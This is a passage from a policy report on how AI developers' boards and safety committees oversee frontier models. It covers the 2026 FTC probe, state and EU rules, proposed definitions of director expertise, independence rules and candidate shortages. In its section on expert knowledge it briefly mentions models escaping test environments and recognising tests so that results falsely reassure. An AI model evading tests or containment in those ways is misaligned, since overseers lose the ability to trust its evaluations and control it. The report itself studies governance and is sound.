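An investigation is probably the most likely source of a binding requirement for a particular developer. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month.

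The FTC has general authority over unfair or deceptive practices. A deception case would need a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, such as a public statement that a company monitors all its tests when it does not. An unfairness case would need substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed. Neither theory concerns directors' qualifications. In a settlement, however, the FTC can ask for changes well beyond the original violation. Its order against Facebook, for example, required a committee with minimum standards for every member.

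A repeat is less likely with Anthropic or OpenAI, partly because the FTC would negotiate from a weaker position. Facebook had allegedly broken an earlier order, which exposed it to very large penalties, but the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. The FTC could also close the inquiry without action, or accept an order that only forbids misleading statements about safety. But Anthropic has new shareholders and OpenAI is considering going public, which gives both companies reasons to prefer a settlement to years of litigation.

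The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the task force behind the Accord, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* in early October, days before the subpoenas became public. The two roles might conflict, because an agency head who has endorsed self-policing may hesitate to show that it failed. They might also reinforce each other, if the FTC modeled an order on the Accord's four layers. The companies would then be legally bound to maintain the independent committee they had promised. Its members would need expertise only if the FTC's lawyers added that requirement, as their predecessors did for privacy.

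A broken promise under the Accord might even support a legal case. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to make sure those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that advertised its independent safety committee to customers but never convened it would be taking a legal risk. It would not run that risk by convening a committee whose members were uninformed, because it never promised that they would have expertise.

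### Bills in Congress

No known bill before Congress proposes putting an AI expert on a developer's board. The closest precedent is the Cybersecurity Disclosure Act, which Senator Jack Reed introduced in 2015 and again in later Congresses, but which never passed. It would have made the SEC require companies to disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise and, if none did, to explain what other steps they had taken into account when choosing directors. This disclose-or-explain rule would have been slightly stronger than the item the SEC proposed in 2022 and dropped.

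Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law in 2026. Trump opposes legislation, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report on AI, according to Duball. Pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027. WilmerHale expects the next Congress, after large Democratic gains in the November elections, to increase oversight and investigations of AI companies. Hearings into the incidents of 2026 would give Congress its first opportunity to question directors under oath about what they had understood.

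The table sets out how the main texts treat a developer's overseers.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Oversight body at the developer | Independence | Who must be competent | Directors' expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Board committee | Required, undefined | Nobody specified | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | None; the company describes its own governance | No rule for directors | Nobody specified | None |
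| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No known rule for directors | Nobody specified | None known |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | None; they concern outside verifiers and auditors | Required of auditors | Standards for auditors cover independence, transparency and integrity | None |
| California's November proposals | Recommendations | None; state standards and outside testing | Required of testers | Not specified in the governor's summary | None |
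| EU AI Act | Partly in force; high-risk duties postponed | None | Required of notified bodies and the scientific panel | Human overseers, notified bodies, the scientific panel | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, as a way to show compliance | Board committee or other suitable body | Required if the body is not the board | Model evaluators | None |
| China's 2023 technology ethics measures | In force | Ethics review committee | Some outside members | Committee members, by field | None |

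## How a requirement for AI developers could be written, and the case against one

Lawmakers who wanted AI developers' directors to understand AI would have to decide which companies to cover and which body within each company the rule would bind. They would also have to decide what an expert must know, how to prove that knowledge, who would check it, and what would happen if the expert's seat became vacant. Existing rules in accounting, banking and nuclear power offer tested wording for most of these decisions. The hardest part is finding experts who do not depend on the industry they would oversee.

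### Companies and bodies

Naming the companies the law covers would be simplest, but a list soon goes out of date. The six signatories of the White House Accord include Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which train large models. California's SB 53 instead sets thresholds for computing power and revenue. Thresholds apply the same test to every company, but as training methods improve, a company could build an equally dangerous model with less computing power. The law could therefore let a regulator add any developer whose models match those of the companies already covered. The revenue threshold is worth keeping because a small laboratory would struggle to attract a qualified director.

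It is less obvious which body the requirement should cover. If a law required a safety researcher on the board of the company that trains the models, OpenAI's two would not count, because Kolter and Christiano sit on the nonprofit's board and are only observers on the company's. A better law would apply to whichever body can stop a model's training or release, and would make a company create one if it has none. At Anthropic, the law would cover the board and arguably also the trust, which must approve certain risk assessments.

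A further objection is that an expertise requirement may not work when the developer is a subsidiary. Google DeepMind answers to Alphabet's board, which also oversees search, advertising and cloud computing and may seldom discuss a particular model. An expert on the parent's board could therefore have little chance to use their expertise, and one on a subsidiary's board could be powerless if the parent can overrule it. The law could put the duty on the parent and let it comply through a committee with written authority over the subsidiary's models. At least one of the parent's directors should sit on that committee, so that its warnings reach the parent's board.

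### What the expert should know

Four kinds of knowledge are relevant:

- Machine learning helps a director follow how a model was trained and why its behaviour changed.
- Safety evaluation is the study of how to test models for dangerous capabilities or attempts to escape control. A director who knows it can tell when a reassuring result means little, for example because the model recognised the test.
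- Security covers thieves who want to copy a model and, since the incidents of 2026, models that break out of their test environments.
- Risk management in a hazardous industry, such as aviation or drugs, teaches how warnings get lost and how commercial pressure wears down safety margins.

The case for a reserved seat is strongest for experts in safety evaluation, because the committee's main decision is whether the tests justify going ahead. A machine learning professor may never have designed such a test. An airline's safety chief will know which questions to ask but may not be able to judge the answers.

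Proof is harder than in accounting, because AI safety has no licence and some of its best researchers have no doctorate. A record of relevant work is the best substitute, since it leaves papers, test reports and job titles that outsiders can check. An illustrative definition, in the form "understands X, acquired through Y", could read:

> A frontier safety expert understands how developers train frontier models and test them for dangerous capabilities and attempts to evade control, and how such tests can give false reassurance. The expert gained this understanding through at least five years of designing, running or critically reviewing such tests, or researching the alignment, robustness or security of AI models. At least two of those years fall within the last four.

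A broad version would lower the standard of understanding and open more routes to it:

> A frontier safety expert understands the main ways a frontier model could cause severe harm and can assess whether a developer's tests and controls address them. The expert gained this understanding through the work named in the narrow version, or through a senior post in software engineering, in computer security, or in managing safety in an industry where failures can kill people.

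The SEC made a similar change in 2003, when it replaced experience of preparing accounts with the ability to assess them.

### Who would pass

Public biographies give enough information to apply both versions of the requirement to nine people who held such posts in late 2026. The biographies show whether someone followed a qualifying route, but not how much they understood of the work.

| Person | Post | Relevant career | Narrow | Broad |
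|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI committee | Research on model safety and robustness | Pass | Pass |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI committee | Alignment research; model testing for the government | Pass | Pass |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI committee | Led the National Security Agency | Fail | Pass |
| Adam D'Angelo | OpenAI committee | Chief executive of Quora; former technology chief of Facebook | Fail | Probably pass |
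| Nicole Seligman | OpenAI committee | Lawyer and media executive | Fail | Fail |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic director | Chief executive of Novartis | Fail | Probably pass |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic director | Former finance chief of Microsoft | Fail | Fail |
| Chris Stubbs | Anthropic trustee | Astrophysicist | Fail | Fail |
| Ben Bernanke | Anthropic trustee | Economist; chaired the Federal Reserve | Fail | Fail |

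Kolter most clearly fits the definition. According to OpenAI, his research includes automated methods for evaluating the robustness of AI models, which is almost the definition's wording. Narasimhan is harder to classify. Anthropic credits him with overseeing the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, so he knows how a company proves to a sceptical regulator that a product is safe, but an interview would have to establish whether he could assess a test of an AI model. Liddell sits on the board of a nuclear fusion company, but a board seat is not responsibility for safety, and a rule that counted it would let directors qualify one another by appointing each other to boards.

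Stubbs is the most awkward case among those who would fail the requirement. After a career of weighing scientific evidence, he may well read a test report more critically than D'Angelo would. A clause allowing "other relevant experience" would let him qualify, but it would also let in almost anyone else a board wanted.

The narrow version would also test a claim Anthropic has made to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as intended to have "expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees in October 2026 cover the last three well, but none would qualify as a safety expert.

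Neither version requires the expert to be independent of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would presumably meet the narrow version, and Anthropic could then give him the reserved seat.

### Who checks, and what follows a vacancy

If the board alone decides who qualifies, it can stretch the definition to fit a director it already has. It would be better to require the board to publish which part of the candidate's work qualifies, and to give a regulator about two months to object. The regulator would need staff who can tell a good safety paper from a bad one. In the United States, they would most likely come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates frontier models but has no power over boards. Christiano still advises CAISI, and the field is so small that the people who check candidates will often have worked with them.

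Besides reviewing a candidate's career record, the regulator could use an interview to hand them a real safety report with some results removed and ask what was missing. Two of the three research boards in the 2009 undercover test stopped a dangerous study by asking that kind of question.

Vacancies are common enough that a requirement would need a clause to cover them. By early October 2026, one of the board seats that Anthropic's trust fills had been empty for months. OpenAI depends heavily on Kolter, the only person besides the attorney general named in its agreement with California (Fortune, 2025).

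If leaving the expert's seat empty has no consequence, managers benefit from not filling it. But if a vacancy immediately halts all releases, a single resignation could stop the company, and the board would rush to appoint whoever was available. A compromise would allow six months to find a successor. During that time, an outside specialist would review each safety report and give the committee a written opinion. If the seat were still empty after six months, the committee could no longer approve a release, just as an American research ethics board cannot approve a study without its nonscientist member. The rule should also cover internal use of new models, or a company could keep running its most dangerous systems in-house while the seat was empty.

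### Expertise against independence

Most people who know how to test frontier models learned it at a developer or in work that a developer paid for. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study in which the large majority of the computer science professors examined had taken money from a big technology company or worked for one. Such ties do not prove bias, but *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) counts an interest as a conflict if it tends to make someone's judgement less reliable, whether or not the person ever acts on it.

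Organisations that test AI models already face this problem. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside developers. Under its conditions, developers would not own or govern the evaluators' organisations or do other significant business with them, and no payment would depend on the findings.

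Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's longer standard is easier to get around. Its employment question covers only whether evaluators simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. In one assessment of Anthropic, the checklist recorded "No" even though an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The evaluators' report disclosed the talks, but the question didn't cover them. Bak-Coleman also points to someone who consulted for OpenAI and later helped evaluate one of the models involved.

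Conflict-of-interest rules are stricter in medicine. The journal *PNAS* treats any competing interest from the previous 48 months as relevant. Two American heart associations also count ties to a company whose product competes with the one under review. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote. Ties to competitors matter in AI as well. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI.

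An independence clause modelled on these rules could bar the expert from holding a job, shares or a paid contract at any frontier developer. It could also exclude anyone the company itself had employed in the previous 48 months, and bar the expert from taking a job there for a year after leaving the seat. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, would meet the 48-month condition. The one-year wait would have stopped Cuéllar from moving straight from Anthropic's trust to its management, as he did after about seven months as a trustee.

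Candidates' own declarations would not be enough to enforce this. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that researchers with ten years of industry ties declared them in only about 58 percent of their papers, and those with a single year's tie in about 52 percent. The study covers social media research, but AI safety researchers have similar reasons to omit their ties. The regulator should therefore also ask developers whom they have paid.

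### Whether enough candidates exist

Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve developers with published safety policies. Reserving one to three seats at each would require 12 to 36 different people. One person could not fill seats at two developers, because American antitrust law generally bars anyone from sitting on the boards of two competitors, and no developer would share its secrets with a rival's director.

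About 620 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at known organisations in 2025, and their number had been growing by about 21 percent a year. At that rate, there would be around 750 by late 2026. If growth was steady and nobody left, about 290 of them (750 ÷ 1.21^5) would have at least five years in the field. The count misses many academics who do similar work under another name, so the high estimate is twice as large.

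Nobody knows how many of these people work for a developer, own shares in one, or receive grants or contracts from one. More than a quarter of those counted in 2025 worked either for a developer or for one of the four organisations that now assess OpenAI. Many others must have grants or shares. The estimates below assume that such ties rule out either 80 or 60 percent of the people, and that one in four of the rest would be willing and suited to serve on a board.

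| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers, late 2026 | 750 | 1,500 |
| With five years' experience | 290 | 580 |
| Without ties to any developer | 58 | 232 |
| Willing and suited to serve | 15 | 58 |

On the low estimate, each developer could fill one seat under the narrow definition, with three people left over. On the high estimate, developers could fill all 36 seats. The one-in-four figure is a guess, and halving it would reduce the low estimate to about seven people, too few for each developer to fill even one seat.

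The independence clause matters as much as the definition. If the rule allowed past grants and excluded only current jobs, shares and contracts, it might rule out 40 percent of candidates instead of 80. The low estimate of eligible candidates would then rise to about 43. The broad definition would remove the shortage, since many more people have held senior posts in security or industrial safety. A sensible rule might therefore reserve one seat at each developer for an expert under the narrow definition and apply the broad one to any others. OpenAI's committee would already meet the knowledge requirement, but its members' biographies do not list grants or consulting work, so they do not show whether it would meet the independence requirement.

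### Do boards need AI experts at all?

*Board Oversight of AI: Do Boards Need AI Experts?* (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, 2026), posted on Harvard's governance forum by lawyers at Debevoise, makes the fullest recent case against designated experts. The lawyers argue that few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the other qualities a public company director needs, and that many of those few have investments or business ties in the industry. Appointing an AI expert may also lead people to ask why the board has no expert on cybersecurity or political risk. Delaware law allows directors to rely in good faith on managers and advisers instead.

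Most companies can reasonably follow this advice, but the memo's own reasoning makes an exception for developers. It says that AI is fundamental enough to require an expert at only a "very small" share of companies, and a company whose only important product is a frontier model must be one of them. Relying on managers also works worst at a developer, where the board has to check the managers' own judgement about safety. The lawyers do encourage boards to appoint a good expert if they find one.

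The National Association of Corporate Directors had earlier taken the opposite position. In October 2024 it called on boards to rethink their membership because of AI, and David Kenny, co-chair of the commission behind the report, told reporters that they should be "aggressive" about it, according to Bloomberg Law. His co-chair, Nora Denzel, expected boardrooms to change more in the next 12 to 18 months than they had in the past decade. Eighteen months later, Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026) reported that only 13 percent of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI-related expertise. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 66 percent of directors said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI. Urging boards to change seems to have achieved little, though these figures mostly describe companies that buy AI rather than build it.

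#### Deference

Gesser and colleagues worry that other directors will defer to the expert, ask fewer questions and stop learning about AI themselves. This could easily happen on a committee where only one member has published in the field. But without an expert, the same directors would defer to managers, who have more to gain from a release. Audit committees have also had the opposite problem, since financial experts with low standing seem easier to ignore. A second expert would help with both, because two specialists will sometimes disagree in front of their colleagues. The rule could also copy the SEC's safe harbour, under which naming an expert does not reduce anyone else's duties.

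#### Expertise that goes out of date

A researcher who left the laboratory in 2021 has never worked on the models of 2026. The definition requires two years' work within the last four, which deals with the ordinary ageing of an expert's knowledge, and the regulator could reassess the expert every few years. Some knowledge also lasts longer than any model, such as knowledge of the many ways a test can fail to measure what its designers intended.

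These answers may not hold if AI begins to automate its own development. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted that AI will be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He thinks six months of such research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A part-time director could not keep up with that, and neither could most full-time researchers. An expert would be most useful before the process starts, in deciding whether to allow it.

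#### A shared outlook

Experts may know the dangers and still accept them too readily, because their friends, funders and former colleagues do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) offers indirect support for this worry. It found that papers funded by big tech companies were more insular in what they cited. Expertise also did not make the Tuskegee researchers more careful with other people's lives, or the finance specialists on American bank boards more careful with other people's money.

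Christiano is a clear counterexample. He wrote on joining OpenAI's board that most people could die if companies build superintelligent AI without much more robust alignment, and that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take national and international coordination. But one such expert does not show what the next will be like, and a company under commercial pressure can look for one who is less worried. A definition of expertise cannot require pessimism, but a rule on membership could require someone from outside the industry to serve alongside the expert, as on research ethics boards. The law could also take the choice of expert away from the chief executive.

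#### A seat without power

A qualified board or committee member changes little without staff, information or authority, as SVB and the Co-operative Bank both showed. This is the best reason not to pass an expertise requirement by itself. The requirement could come with a budget for staff, direct access to test results and employees, and a formal right to delay a model's release. OpenAI's committee has the right to delay a release but may not have a budget for staff.

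Adding these powers would make the law harder to pass, since companies that might tolerate an extra director will resist one with a veto. A seat with no powers might do harm if it reassured the public, but its holder could at least record in the minutes that a test was inadequate.

### Alternatives to a designated expert

Required training would be the easiest to introduce. Kenny and Denzel (2024, *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*) quote a member of their commission who wanted a minimum standard of technological proficiency for every director. They recommend learning plans and outside advisory boards, and describe one company that offers directors optional webinars every two months. But their signs of proficiency include "the ability to enable and not impede progress by the management team", and a safety committee exists to impede managers when necessary. Courses also wouldn't give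 directors an expert's experience.

A collective competence standard would require the committee's members to cover machine learning, evaluation, security and hazardous-industry risk between them. This suits AI oversight because hardly anyone knows all four fields. OpenAI's committee arguably covers the first three, and Narasimhan covers the fourth on Anthropic's board. But a lenient regulator could accept members with little expertise in each field. Also reserving one seat for an expert in safety evaluation would protect the field that matters most.

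Personal liability affects directors' motives rather than their knowledge. Delaware's courts excuse even gross negligence in oversight, but a statute could penalise directors who approve a release without reading the safety assessment. Britain's Senior Managers Regime makes named people answerable in a similar way. Liability would have been a suitable remedy for Enron's directors, who knew about the risks and allowed them. It gives an uninformed director a strong reason to seek advice, but no way to tell whether the advice is good. It could also drive away the few specialists available, unless a safe harbour held them to the same standard as other directors.

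Outside auditors can spend months on what a committee covers in an afternoon. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it has an interest in better terms, but the concern is justified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that they lack the employee-level access Altman promised. Directors also still have to settle any dispute between the auditors and the managers.

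Paid technical staff who work only for the committee are the strongest alternative. Five full-time researchers would know far more about a developer's models than any part-time director, and they would not need to be famous, willing to sit on a board or used to confronting chief executives. The shortage of candidates would be less severe because staff need less experience, though they would have to give up developers' salaries and shares. It would also be easier for a law to require such a team than to define an expert director. The law could set a minimum size and budget and let only the committee hire and dismiss the staff. But the staff would have no vote, and if none of the directors could judge their work, the committee would have to trust them much as it now trusts the managers.
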